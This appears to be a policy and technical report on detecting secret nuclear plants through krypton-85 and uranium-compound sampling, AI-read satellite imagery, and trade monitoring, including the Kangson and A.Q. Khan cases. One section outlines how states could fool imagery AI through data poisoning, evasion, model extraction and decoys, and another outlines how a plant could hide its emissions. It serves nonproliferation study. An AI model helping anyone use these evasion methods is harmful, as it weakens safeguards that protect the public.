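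Kemp estimated the leak from a plant big enough to support one uranium bomb a year. He took the leak rate from an American conversion plant of the 1960s, which lost about a quarter of a gram of uranium for every kilogram it processed. At that rate, the secret plant would release about 10 grams of the gas a day. Kemp ran this through a weather model for central Texas in January 2003 and found that the air 200 to 300 kilometres away would contain about 0.1 picograms of uranyl fluoride per cubic metre (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). That is about a billionth of the dust in city air.

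Kemp could not identify a laboratory method certain to detect uranyl fluoride in a very dilute, mixed sample, although many methods can detect substances at one part in a billion. His result also relies on the leak rate of a single old plant, and assumes there is no legitimate conversion plant nearby whose emissions could confuse the measurements. A newer or more carefully run plant could leak much less. The weather in his example was also somewhat favourable to detection, since about 70 percent of his simulations gave a smaller plume.

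Accidents would be far easier to detect than routine leaks, because a burst valve or cylinder can release up to 100,000 times as much. But a monitoring system cannot depend on operators making mistakes, and Kemp could not work out a useful probability of an accident. Scaling down from one American plant's record suggested a wait of centuries, but most American plants had suffered a cylinder accident, which suggested that one might happen early.

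Ten years later, Kemp still hoped for a detector. In MIT News' *Explained*, he imagined sealed, solar-powered boxes the size of small weather stations that would blow air over a sensor and send an alert if the sensor detected the compound. Analysts could then use weather data to estimate where the dust came from. If they could narrow the source to a few buildings or city blocks, the IAEA could ask to see inside.

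A detector like this would make a bigger difference than any filter for magnetic signals. If it worked at 200 kilometres, a country the size of North Korea might still need dozens of stations, because a plume only reaches places downwind. Better wind models would help to place the stations and trace alerts to their source, but first someone has to build a sensor that recognises the compound, which is a problem in chemistry and optics.

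### Krypton-85 from reprocessing

Krypton-85 is a radioactive gas that forms when uranium atoms split in a reactor. Most of it stays in the fuel until a reprocessing plant cuts the rods open and dissolves them to extract the plutonium. The gas hardly reacts with anything, rain does not wash it out of the air, and the filters that catch most other radioactive emissions let it through.

The physicist Michael Schoeppner has done much of the recent work on whether monitors could use krypton-85 to detect secret reprocessing. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) describes one case in which the fuel that yields 8 kilograms of plutonium, or one "significant quantity", contains about 7.5 grams of the gas. Tritium, another gas from the same fuel, is detectable only up to about 10 kilometres away, even from plants that reprocess more than 15 significant quantities a year.

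Krypton sampling has worked before. In the 1950s British aircraft flew over the Soviet Union, usually above 6 kilometres, and brought back bottles of air for analysis. In the 1980s independent scientists estimated total Soviet plutonium production from the average krypton level in the northern hemisphere, after subtracting the known American share. Both efforts were easier because few other countries had released much of the gas.

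Civilian reprocessing, mainly at La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain, has since added much more krypton-85. The gas has a half-life of 10.8 years, so it lingers for decades and spreads around the world. By Schoeppner's figures, the krypton released with one significant quantity of plutonium is about 1/43,000 of the amount already in the atmosphere, so monitors have to detect the plume before it mixes with the rest.

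Close to a plant, they can do so very well. Schoeppner gives these detection limits from measurements around a former reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in Germany:

| Distance from plant | Smallest detectable rate of plutonium separation | Time to separate 8 kg at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 km | 2 g a week | about 80 years |
| 5 km | 40 g a week | about 4 years |
| 40 km | 200 g a week | about 9 months |
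| 130 km | 1,000 g a week | about 2 months |

From the nearest point to the farthest, the distance grows by a factor of 186 and the smallest detectable rate by a factor of 500. Over that distance, the magnetic field of a centrifuge plant would weaken by a factor of more than six million. Reprocessing is easier to find, and the main physical reason is that the wind carries krypton in a plume that thins out gradually.

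Local weather can change these figures. At Tokai in Japan, the limit at 60 kilometres was 6,300 grams a week, far higher than the limit at twice that distance from Karlsruhe. Wind direction also matters. Schoeppner calculated that a station in south-western Jordan would detect Israel's reprocessing plant at Dimona on only about 10 percent of days, assuming the plant separates 18 kilograms of plutonium a year. At Yongbyon in North Korea, the hills and winds keep the gas close to the plant. Instruments in Pyongyang, about 100 kilometres away, might detect it on 15 percent of the days when the plant releases gas, but detection from outside the country is unlikely.

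That may be why the CIA arranged for Russian intelligence officers to place American detection equipment in Russia's embassy in Pyongyang in the 1990s. Schoeppner notes that observers assume the equipment measured krypton-85.

### Searching for a plant at an unknown location

For a known site, two or three stations downwind can show whether reprocessing has stopped. If nobody knows where the plant is, stations have to cover the whole region. At the 300-kilometre spacing Schoeppner considers, an area of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of China or the United States, would need roughly 110 stations. If each cost as much as a station in the existing network for detecting nuclear tests, the total would be 110 to 220 million dollars, plus running costs. Schoeppner thinks such a network would be too expensive for a treaty. A rich government could pay for it, but would have to persuade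 other countries to host the stations.

The alternative is to take air samples at random places. The chance that at least one sample lands in a detectable plume is

1 − (1 − plume area ÷ search area)^number of samples

Schöppner, Walker and Glaser (2015), in *Detecting Clandestine Plutonium Separation Activities with Krypton-85*, applied this to an imaginary plant in South America, where the krypton background varies little (Schöppner is the German spelling of the same researcher's name). If the plant separated 8 kilograms of plutonium a week, its plume would be detectable over about 175,000 square kilometres. That is about 0.1 percent of the world's land. A single random sample would almost certainly miss it, but 1,000 samples would have a 63 percent chance of at least one hit, since 1 − 0.999^1000 is 0.63. (Without rounding the land share to 0.1 percent, the chance is about 69 percent.)

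A plant that separated 8 kilograms a month would have a detectable plume of 25,000 square kilometres, and 1,000 samples would have a 15 percent chance of finding it. With 100 samples, the chance would fall to less than 2 percent for this plant and to 10 percent for a faster one.

The slower plant is easier to find than these numbers suggest, because searchers have more time. To find the faster plant before it has enough plutonium for a bomb, they have to collect all 1,000 samples within a week, or 143 a day. At that pace, they would collect nearly 4,300 samples in the month the slower plant needs, and would have about a 51 percent chance of finding it.

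Either way, the search would require many air samples. The one-week search alone would require about as many samples as the IAEA now collects in a year. Standard equipment takes 4 to 12 hours to measure the krypton in one air sample, so each instrument can process only two to six a day.

Regional searches are more practical. Schoeppner estimates that taking 50 samples a day across 10 million square kilometres would give a 90 percent chance of finding a plant before it separates its first 8 kilograms of plutonium, if it separates at least that much each month. If the plant took a year to separate that amount, 50 samples a day would give only about a 50 percent chance, and reaching 90 percent would take about 150. In *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East*, he proposes that three to five aircraft could collect the samples for the Middle East on daily flights. North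 Korea is much smaller, so two or three samples a day might be enough there.

This is more hopeful than Schoeppner and Glaser's *Present and future potential of krypton-85* (2016), which concluded that only plants separating 8 kilograms a week or more could be found with a feasible effort today. The earlier paper covered sampling across the world, so much of the difference comes from the larger search area. In Europe, even a regional search would be nearly impossible because krypton-85 from La Hague would mask a small plant.

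The flights would also need permission. Cold War aircraft could sample from high altitude because there was so little krypton in the air. The background is now higher, so aircraft have to fly below about 1 to 2 kilometres to catch a fresh plume before it spreads, and a government hiding production is unlikely to allow that.

### What good guidance is worth

The formula also shows that AI could help most by helping analysts narrow the search area. Suppose they correctly narrow it to one tenth of the world's land. The plume of the faster plant then covers 1 percent of the search area instead of 0.1 percent, and 100 samples have a 63 percent chance of finding it, the same as 1,000 random samples across all land. If the searchers still take 1,000 samples, their chance of finding the slower plant rises from 15 percent to about 81 percent.

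No likely improvement in krypton detectors would save as much for as little money as narrowing the area to be searched. Searchers can do some of this without AI by leaving out deserts and mountains that lack the roads, power and housing a reprocessing plant needs. *Screening of Potential Sites for Undeclared Nuclear Facilities*, an older paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warned that monitoring large areas might require many sampling sites and "exorbitant costs". AI could narrow the search further by using satellite images, purchases or other clues to rank places.

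If the guidance picks the wrong tenth, the samples will find nothing. If analysts choose correctly 80 percent of the time, 100 samples give about a 51 percent chance of detection. If they are right only 15 percent of the time, scattering the same samples at random would work just as well. Even quite unreliable guidance can therefore be useful, though keeping some samples for places the model ranks as unlikely would be sensible. Otherwise, a state that learned the rankings would know which places were not being sampled.

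### What better wind models and detectors can add

Analysts can already use wind models to trace gas back toward its source. *Assessment of emissions from noble gas background sources* (Ross and Brander, 2025) describes running a model backward for more than 10,000 krypton samples, collected over twenty years at about ten stations, to see whether it could distinguish between emitters. *20 years of Krypton-85 measurements revisited*, by Brander, Ross and colleagues, uses detailed emission records from La Hague to calculate how much of the krypton at each station came from there. It leaves open whether the method could identify a new reprocessing plant.

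Schoeppner's simulations suggest a limit to how much wind models can help. If all declared reprocessing stopped, the plumes from known plants would disappear within days, and searchers would need 20 percent fewer samples on average and up to 50 percent fewer in some regions. A perfect wind model with perfect emission records would bring the same saving by letting analysts subtract those plumes, but the steady background that has built up since the 1940s would remain.

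A good wind model would help more with following up suspicious samples. Schoeppner counts a sample as suspicious if it exceeds the expected level by two standard deviations. A little over 2 percent of innocent samples would exceed that threshold by chance, so a programme that took 50 samples a day would have about one false alarm a day. The model could trace some of the high readings to a known plant and, for the others, show where to take the next sample.

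More accurate instruments might reduce the number of samples needed by more than better models would. In regions with few passing plumes, the main obstacle is a measurement error of about 3 percent, which can hide a faint plume. Halving that error would have roughly the same effect as letting half of the background decay. Schoeppner's estimates for ten years without emissions suggest this would cut the number of samples by about half.

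The newest type of detector, which traps and counts single krypton atoms, was still under development when Schoeppner described it. It could process six to eight samples a day and would need only 1 or 2 litres of air for each, compared with at least 200 litres for standard equipment. Small drones could carry bottles of that size. This would make a sampling programme much cheaper, even if each sample were no more likely to come from the plume.

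Political decisions about civilian reprocessing could help searchers as much as any of this. Sellafield closed one reprocessing plant in 2018 and the other in July 2022, and the *Environmental Performance Review* (2026) reports a significant fall in the site's krypton-85 emissions. The German measurements show a slight decline in the background since 2017. But La Hague is still operating, and it released about five times as much krypton-85 as Sellafield in 2010, by Schöppner and colleagues' figures. If it and all other declared plants stopped, searchers would need 60 percent fewer samples after ten years and 90 percent fewer after thirty, according to Schoeppner.

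### Countermeasures and newer sensors

Kemp's 2016 review of the field, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, noted that nobody had deployed a robust detection system. He attributed this to cost, the limits of detectors, uncertainty about the signals and simple countermeasures. He thought research could improve the prospects for detection, but that long-term verification would have to rely on other methods because of the countermeasures.

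Capturing krypton could make a plant much harder to detect. Known methods can capture 99 percent or more of the gas before it leaves the plant. With that much captured, a plant separating 8 kilograms of plutonium a week would release less krypton per week than an ordinary plant that took a year to separate the same amount. By Schoeppner's averages, its detectable plume would shrink from about 120,000 square kilometres to less than 850. A detector a hundred times more sensitive, which nobody has, could restore some of the lost area.

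Capture is much harder in practice than these figures imply. Schoeppner knew of no reprocessing plant that had installed a system for this purpose. He expected any such system to be a prototype, which might slow the work down and could accidentally release a large amount of gas at once. This difficulty currently helps those searching for secret plants, but AI could reduce it. If a model can help engineers troubleshoot a centrifuge, it can presumably help them with a gas capture system too.

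Sensors have improved since Kemp's review. *Detection of Ultra-Trace Heavy metals in Aerosols with pg^m3 Sensitivity* (2025) reports an experiment in which a laser made airborne particles glow and a detector 10 metres away identified lead at 0.47 picograms per cubic metre. That is within a factor of five of the concentration Kemp calculated for uranyl fluoride 200 to 300 kilometres from a conversion plant. Sensitivity may therefore no longer be the biggest obstacle. But the experiment detected lead, and a detector for conversion plants would have to distinguish uranyl fluoride from naturally occurring uranium in ordinary, dirty air.

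Another laser experiment shows that the range for detecting radiation is still short. In *Remote detection of radioactive material using a short pulse CO2 laser* (2024), researchers detected a small polonium source from 10 metres. They calculated that a similar method could detect a caesium source at 100 metres, well beyond the range of current detectors, but that much longer distances would be difficult. A range of 100 metres would help a team check a building it already suspected, but not find the building in the first place.

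Quantum sensors use the behaviour of atoms to measure extremely weak magnetic fields, but their sensitivity would do little to extend Habib's range for detecting centrifuge motors. The noise that limits that range comes mostly from lightning, which a more sensitive instrument would pick up along with the motors. Quantum sensors could be smaller or easier to deploy in large numbers, which would help filter out the noise, but the motors' magnetic field would still weaken with the cube of distance and could still be shielded.

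Drones and cheap sensor networks could make monitoring less expensive. Glaser and Niemeyer add that moving sensors are harder to evade than fixed stations because they are less predictable. They also expect machine learning to sort through large amounts of noisy readings and flag places for a specialist to examine. These methods answer some of Kemp's 2016 complaints well but do much less about his main one, because adding sensors doesn't help detect gas that never leaves the building.

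Kemp's conclusion therefore still looks right for any system that has to work alone. But even a successful countermeasure gives the hiding state more equipment to buy, more people to trust and another thing that can break down. A sampling programme that forced a state to capture its krypton could slow the state down without ever detecting the gas.

### Why plutonium is easier to find than enriched uranium

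Making plutonium releases reactor heat and krypton. The reactor also emits antineutrinos, which pass through almost anything, so no shielding can hide them, but they are also hard to detect. Glaser and Niemeyer say that it is fairly easy to confirm that a nearby reactor is running, but vastly harder to discover an unknown one from far away.

A state that wants highly enriched uranium can avoid all of this. The magnetic signal from its centrifuge plant can be detected from 3 kilometres away at best. Dust from its conversion plant might be detectable at 200 kilometres or more, but only with an instrument that nobody has demonstrated. If the state obtained uranium hexafluoride from abroad, it might not need the conversion plant.

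Better krypton monitoring would make secret plutonium production riskier, giving states another reason to choose centrifuges, which Kemp thinks nearly any country could build. The monitoring would still be useful against states that have spent fuel but no uranium programme. Other states might just hide an enrichment plant instead of a reprocessing plant.

The two routes also differ in how much warning they give. Krypton appears when the state is already separating plutonium, the last step before it has material for a bomb. If the plant works quickly, the plume is large, but the government that detects it may have only days to act. Conversion comes before enrichment, so uranyl fluoride could reveal a programme months earlier, before the centrifuges receive any gas. A working detector for that compound would do more to expose secret enrichment than removing any amount of noise from the centrifuges'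 signals.

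## Satellite imagery read by machines

Satellites can help searchers narrow down where to look for a hidden plant's emissions, and they can pass over a country without its permission.

In a satellite search, a satellite takes an image, an AI model flags an object or a change in it, an analyst checks the flag, and a government or research group names the site. AI can also help with the checking. It can't flag a site that no satellite has photographed, or distinguish a centrifuge hall from other workshops if they look the same in the image.

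Jingjie He explains in *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026) that there are too few trained analysts to study everything satellites now collect, and that even good analysts miss faint patterns. Some organisations already use AI for this work. The data company Orbital Insight used machine learning in a joint project to help identify a possible centrifuge assembly plant under construction in Iran. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States uses AI to remove haze from images, count objects and classify buildings by function.

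How much AI helps depends on the number of images. The IAEA's roughly 2,800 commercial images in 2025 came to about eight a day, which a small team could look through by eye. Scanning whole countries that way would be much harder. A single image of North Korea at one-metre resolution would contain about 120 billion pixels, and a large centrifuge hall might fill 5,000 of them.

### Reactors and diffusion plants

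Optical images show buildings, vehicles and steam. Thermal images show how warm roofs and water are, but usually in much less detail. Radar satellites send out their own microwaves, so they can record the shape of a site at night or through cloud. They do not measure heat, and a metal roof blocks their view of what is inside.

A working plutonium reactor is the easiest plant to recognise because of its heat. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, found that many such reactors used cooling towers tens of metres high. Both the tower and its vapour can be visible in an image with one-metre resolution. Other reactors release warm water into a river or lake, where it can be visible even in coarse thermal images.

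A reprocessing plant has no such obvious sign. At Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, analysts mostly watch for smoke from a separate heating plant that supplies the reprocessing laboratory with steam. Smoke shows that something is going on but doesn't show what the steam is for. UN experts and the IAEA saw smoke for about nine months in 2022 and 2023, when the steam was probably being used for waste treatment, not plutonium separation.

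Enrichment plants also used to be easy to see. Before centrifuges took over, most used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers repeatedly. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, tested whether satellite images could show that such a plant was running. The test used images of the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, whose three main buildings each covered 11 to 13 hectares, taken by Landsat-5, an American government satellite with thermal pixels 120 metres across.

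Bernstein calculated that the plant's heat would make its roofs at least 5 or 6 degrees Celsius warmer than the surrounding air, and usually 10 to 15 degrees. In both images he analysed, from 1991 and 1994, all three buildings stood out clearly, even though a cold wind was blowing in the first. By 1994 the operators had shut down most of the equipment in one building, and its roof looked cooler than the others, but Bernstein thought the data too uncertain to be sure that the shutdown was the reason.

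Even for these huge buildings, the weather limited what satellites could show. Bernstein kept only 50 of about 200 images taken over ten years, rejecting those with too much cloud, corrupted data or no online preview. He concluded that thermal images could prompt an inspection but could not verify a plant's status on their own.

### Why a centrifuge hall is harder to see

According to Bernstein, a centrifuge plant uses about a tenth of the energy and has about a tenth of the roof area of a diffusion plant with the same output. He suggested that a building should cover about ten thermal pixels for analysts to tell whether it is running. The main hall at Kangson, a North Korean enrichment site near Pyongyang, measures about 110 by 50 metres and would cover only one and a half pixels in a Landsat-7 thermal image. Covering ten pixels would require a thermal camera with a resolution of about 23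 metres, or about 7 metres for the 500-square-metre plant that Habib modelled.

Sharper cameras will help only if the roof is noticeably warm. Bernstein's ratios imply that centrifuge and gaseous diffusion plants produce about the same heat per square metre, in which case better resolution would solve much of the problem. But the National Research Council's estimate of 300 kilowatts for a 10,000-square-metre centrifuge plant works out to only 30 watts per square metre. Portsmouth, a gaseous diffusion plant, used about 6,000 watts per square metre at full capacity, although its cooling towers carried away most of the resulting heat.

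Observations of Yongbyon fit the lower figure better. *Yongbyon Nuclear Center* (2022), a report by the North Korea website 38 North, compared the roofs across the complex after an overnight snowfall early that year. Snow had melted on part of the reactor building, and the river was free of ice where the reactor discharged its cooling water, but the roofs of the centrifuge halls remained white. 38 North's analysts still thought the centrifuges were running, because operators control the temperature in the halls tightly and little heat escapes. Snow had melted on nearby buildings that probably housed the control room and the equipment that feeds gas into the centrifuges and removes it.

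Earlier, in 2015, a team at the consultancy IHS had interpreted the snow differently. It saw snow melting on Yongbyon's second centrifuge hall and concluded that the hall had probably started running, according to Gant News' *Does melting snow on the roof of buildings signify a major increase*. Both teams may have been right, since insulation, wind and sunshine also affect how long snow stays on a roof. But melting snow is weak evidence when analysts can explain both its presence and its absence.

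Thermal images of Yongbyon have given similarly mixed results. Monthly Landsat images from January 2022 to March 2024 showed strong heat over the centrifuge plant in 12 months and little or none in 14, although UN experts judged that the plant ran continuously for almost the whole period. A search that relied on these images would have missed a working plant more often than not, even at a known location. The reprocessing laboratory showed strong heat in 16 months, but observers reported smoke in no more than nine. Its dark roofs and position in a valley can trap the sun's warmth, so some of those heat readings may have been false.

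### What led analysts to Kangson

Kemp wrote in 2008 that centrifuge plants have no distinctive infrared signature. Montgomery, however, argues that a hall of 3D-printed centrifuges would be as warm as a hall of ordinary ones, and that this kind of heat probably led to the discovery of Kangson. He cites The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) for the Kangson claim, but that article describes the site being found in a different way.

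The search began with leaks in the spring of 2018, when a South Korean newspaper reported that American officials had located a secret enrichment plant. The Washington Post then gave its name as "Kangsong", citing the analyst David Albright. Jeffrey Lewis and two colleagues at the Middlebury Institute in California looked for places with that name and found nothing suspicious. They worked out that the correct spelling was Kangson, an old name for Chollima, a steel town just outside Pyongyang.

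Chollima has many large industrial buildings. In the podcast *North Korea's New Old Enrichment Site* (Lewis, Stein and LaFoy, 2018), Lewis describes going through every video his team could find of the town's steelworks and tile factory. They matched each scene to a building to rule it out. One big building in the area never appeared in footage of visits by North Korea's leaders.

The team then bought high-resolution images of that site, according to Gudbergsdottir, who wrote the institute's account of the search. They saw a perimeter wall, a checkpoint, good-quality apartment blocks and a mural of the kind that often marks a leader's visit. The main roof was free of snow in eight winter images from 2017 and 2018. Lewis told The Diplomat that his team could not say whether the building was an enrichment plant. An American official confirmed that it was the site US intelligence called Kangson.

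Analysts found the building through the name and a process of elimination, and the warm roof only added to their suspicion. If the halls at Yongbyon can stay snow-covered while their centrifuges run, a bare roof at Kangson does not point to centrifuges in particular. Lewis also thought the plant might have started as early as 2003, because its roof had no snow on it that winter. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) later noted that interior work was still under way when the snow melted that January. The building gave off heat, as many others do, which fits Kemp's description better than Montgomery's.

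American intelligence had far better satellites but still took years to recognise the site. Construction started in 2001, and an intelligence source told The Diplomat that the United States noticed the site in 2007 but did not suspect a nuclear purpose until 2010. The source did not explain what led to the suspicion. If Lewis is right about when the plant began operating, it may have run for seven years before American analysts suspected it.

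### How certain the identification is now

For years, some specialists doubted that Kangson enriched uranium. 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) found "little tangible evidence" for the claim. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security (2018) described uncertainty among the governments studying the site. In 2020, 38 North published the detailed case against enrichment, arguing that the building was probably a workshop for making centrifuge parts.

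The 2020 article pointed out that Kangson had no visible air-conditioning units, unlike Yongbyon and Pakistan's plant at Kahuta. Kangson's high central hall surrounded by offices resembled a North Korean tractor factory. The windows suggested a heavy upper floor, which would be odd in a building for delicate centrifuges. A centrifuge plant of that size should also receive or send out 40 to 60 cylinders of uranium gas a year, but governments watching the site had told the UN they had seen none.

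The missing cylinders may be weaker evidence than they seem. If each of 60 cylinders spent an hour in the open, one satellite image a day, taken at a random time, would show only two or three of them in a year. The Diplomat's article also described an opening in the main hall that looked large enough for trucks, so some cylinders might never have been visible from above. Governments with near-continuous coverage would have had a better chance of seeing them.

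In September 2024 North Korea's state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un inside a centrifuge hall. A member of the Stanford group that toured Yongbyon's plant in 2010 wrote in 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024) that this was a different hall from the one they saw. Lewis matched the odd shape and the columns of an annex in the photographs to one that North Korea had just built at Kangson, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Photos Likely Show Undeclared North Korea Uranium Enrichment Site, Analysts Say*. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, was not convinced, and said in Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site* that the new space seemed better suited to offices and storage.

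Most of the later evidence favours Lewis. *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment*, by the verification group VERTIC, also places the photographs at Kangson. In August 2026 the IAEA described Kangson as an enrichment facility and reported signs that the annex had started operating in January, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). No inspector has been in North Korea since 2009, so nobody has confirmed this on the ground, but there is now little reason to doubt it.

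In June 2026 state media published photographs of Kim at another plant, a new building in Yongbyon with centrifuges on both floors. The photographs undermine the argument about the upper floor, and a model trained to follow the experts' 2020 checklist might have ruled that building out.

### Training a model on very few examples

An image model learns to recognise a type of building from labelled examples, and there are few enrichment plants to learn from. Zhang and von Hippel list 13 main sites that enriched uranium for weapons, and all but Kahuta have had a diffusion plant. Including civilian plants and those in Iran and North Korea, there are probably a few dozen centrifuge sites at most. Most of them are declared sites that nobody tried to disguise.

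Developers can make up some of the shortage with synthetic images made on a computer. In 2023 Sandia National Laboratories in the United States released Limbo, a dataset of real and synthetic images of uranium hexafluoride containers. According to Kim, the researchers trained models on the synthetic images and tested them on real ones. They warned that a model can learn features unrelated to the object it is supposed to find.

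If every container in the synthetic training images has unusually clean edges, a model may learn to rely on clean edges and miss a dirty container in a real yard. Similarly, a satellite imagery model trained mainly on North Korean nuclear sites might learn to rely on murals, monuments and security fences, which many other important institutions in North Korea also have. It would then flag many ordinary North Korean factories and might miss a centrifuge plant in another country.

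Newer general-purpose models may need fewer nuclear examples because they have learned to recognize pipes, trucks and cooling towers from ordinary pictures. Developers would still struggle to measure how well these models find secret plants. If a model found all ten plants in a test, none of which it had seen before, its true success rate could still be as low as 74 percent, because a model with that rate would find all ten about one time in twenty (0.74^10 is about 0.05). This calculation also assumes that the next secret plant will resemble the ten in the test.

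Kim adds that a model trained heavily on synthetic data may not work equally well in every country, which could make governments reluctant to accept its results. Developers must also choose between missing more plants and raising more false alarms, and false alarms can outnumber real finds when secret plants are rare.

### Deceiving the model

A state that knows machines are reading the images can try to mislead them. An article by He describes four kinds of attack. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training images so that the model learns the wrong patterns. In evasion, an attacker makes small changes to an image, sometimes too subtle for people to notice, that cause a trained model to misread it. An attacker can also try to extract a model's training data, which may contain sensitive intelligence, or copy the model by studying its outputs for many queries.

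The techniques used to design camouflage that fools AI could also create decoys that set off large numbers of false alarms. Researchers still need to study how well such camouflage would work against satellites.

Human checking protects better against decoys than against evasion. An analyst can dismiss a harmless building that a model flags, but may never see the image of a real plant that the model misses. One remedy is to have people review a random sample of the images that the model did not flag.

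He recommends strict control over access to data and models, better monitoring of the systems, and models that can withstand manipulation. He also calls for organisations to share what they know about threats and to plan for attacks that succeed. These measures would make AI analysis more reliable, but they would not reveal a plant inside an ordinary-looking building, and putting up such a building is probably easier than fooling a well-protected model.

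A state can also change what a sensor picks up, with or without meaning to deceive. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* describes an analysis in which the reactor there no longer looked warm in infrared images, although it was running. The most likely explanation was new insulation, which North Korea may have installed just to save energy. Melting ice along the riverbank still showed that the reactor was discharging warm water, so a model that combined several kinds of image would have been less likely to misclassify the reactor as shut down.

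### Watching known sites and finding new ones

AI can help most at sites that analysts already watch, where it can compare each new image with earlier ones and flag changes. There are only a few such sites, so analysts can check every alert, and a new building inside a nuclear complex is suspicious from the start.

Even without AI, analysts can spot new construction in satellite images quickly, as they did at Yongbyon. North Korea began extending its original enrichment plant there in mid-September 2026, and *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon* (Zwirko, 2026) reported the work from commercial images on 29 September. *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the outside was finished by late October. Analysts noticed this building within about two weeks, whereas American intelligence took about six years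 to notice Kangson and nine to suspect its purpose.

The comparison exaggerates the progress in satellite monitoring, because analysts were already watching Yongbyon closely. But images are much more frequent than they used to be. Google Earth's free archive had an image of Kangson from 2001, when the site was farmland, and no other until 2009, when the plant was almost complete. Lewis's team had to find an image from April 2002 elsewhere to see the building under construction.

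Analysts can learn most about a building's purpose before it has a roof, so the timing of images matters. In 2025 they could see the floor plan of the new enrichment building at Yongbyon, with a large central hall and offices around it. The frame was complete on 30 March, and by 10 April a roof covered the central hall, according to 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025). In *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?* (2025), Lewis and Lair measured the hall at about 95 by 24 metres and recognised its similarity to Kangson. They published this a year before Kim's visit showed that centrifuges were inside.

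With frequent images, a model could look for similar floor plans across a whole country. This would be an improvement because no team of people could check every construction site each week. It would work best if states kept reusing the same design, but Montgomery warns that governments also learn from public satellite analysis which buildings are easy to find, and they can change the next one. Many harmless workshops have a similar layout, so the model would give analysts a long list of candidates.

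A clue from another source can make that list much shorter. Once Lewis's team had the name of a town, they only had to rule out the buildings in and around it. AI could speed up the exhausting work of matching video scenes to buildings, and do it for many towns at once. Choosing those towns would still require a lead, such as a defector's account or a record of equipment sent there.

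## Monitoring trade and procurement

Analysts can use purchase records to decide which companies and places to examine more closely. A state planning a secret plant needs special metals, machine tools and instruments, and it usually has to buy some of them abroad. Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* (2021) describes how a state can collect them gradually, through purchases that may each look innocent. The state makes these purchases before the plant starts, sometimes years before.

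Export controls produce some of these records. Governments require a licence to export many goods that have both civilian and nuclear uses, usually when the goods exceed certain technical limits. The exporter has to name the buyer and the intended use, so officials learn that somebody wanted the goods even if they refuse the application. Buyers can avoid attention by ordering substitutes just below the limits, sending goods through a third country or using a front company to hide the real customer. These tricks can leave clues, such as a tiny trading firm that imports precision machinery.

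Payments leave records too, because banks that finance a shipment have to check whether the goods have military uses. But most of this checking still relies on older screening technology, according to *The Conquest of Military Dual-Use Goods Detection in Trade Finance* (McKinney and Stoltenberg, 2025).

### The A.Q. Khan network

A.Q. Khan built Pakistan's enrichment plant using equipment that middlemen, many of them European, bought for him abroad. He later used the same contacts to sell centrifuges to other governments. A press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) describes a network with no rigid hierarchy. Some of the suppliers probably knew what their parts were for, but others did not, because similar parts are used in oil drilling and water treatment equipment.

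Much of the police account comes from B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. Tahir said that in 1994 or 1995 he shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai. The Iranians paid about 3 million dollars in cash, delivered in two briefcases, so no bank's software could have flagged the payment.

Libya was a slower customer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) for Libya reports that Khan first offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official in January 1984. The official turned him down because he thought the work too demanding for Libya. A deal around 1990 brought some drawings and components, which the Libyans considered poor value. They tried again in 1995, received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997, and had a single machine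 working by October 2000.

By then Libya had also received two centrifuges of a more advanced design. It ordered 5,000 of that design, then raised the order to 10,000. The network divided the manufacturing and shipping among companies in several countries, and the IAEA lists 13 in all.

One supplier was SCOPE, a Malaysian factory with about 30 permanent staff that normally made parts for cars and the oil industry. Tahir gave it a one-off order worth about 13 million ringgit, and the staff thought the parts were for oil and gas customers in Dubai. The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, none of it subject to export controls. A Swiss consultant whom Tahir had recommended took back the drawings as soon as each component was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets. The factory sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, and Libya did not appear in its records.

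On 4 October 2003, authorities searched the BBC China, a German-owned ship, in the Italian port of Taranto and seized five containers bound for Libya. The containers held about 25,000 centrifuge parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The police cleared SCOPE's factory of knowingly making centrifuge parts. Their account deserves some caution, because the Taipei Times (2008) reported that the Malaysian prime minister's son had a stake in the factory's parent company.

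Khan's customers used closely related designs, so they needed the same parts. Montgomery argues that this gave foreign governments a pattern to look for and led to better monitoring and export controls. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. They infiltrated the network so thoroughly that they could follow the parts on the ship BBC China from the factory.

Trade records alone would probably not have exposed the shipment. The metal was not under export control, the factory had an ordinary business, and the paper trail ended in Dubai. Even after the seizure, Malaysian nuclear specialists could not confirm from photographs that the parts came from a centrifuge. The police concluded that one had to know about the secret network first. An algorithm searching customs data in 2003 would have had the same difficulty, unless somebody had given it a list of companies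 to watch.

Even with that inside knowledge, those who seized the cargo missed another container of parts for the advanced centrifuge on the same ship, IAEA officials told the Arms Control Association. Tahir claimed that a further consignment of electrical equipment reached Libya without trouble two weeks later.

The operation still came early enough to matter in Libya, which announced in December 2003 that it was giving up its weapons programme. Libya had never received the rotating parts for its advanced centrifuges, and it told the IAEA that it had produced no enriched uranium. Montgomery counts the whole network as a success for nonproliferation because it supplied difficult machines to states that could not use them well and then exposed those states. That judgement is fair for Libya but less convincing for North Korea, which soon made its own centrifuge parts.

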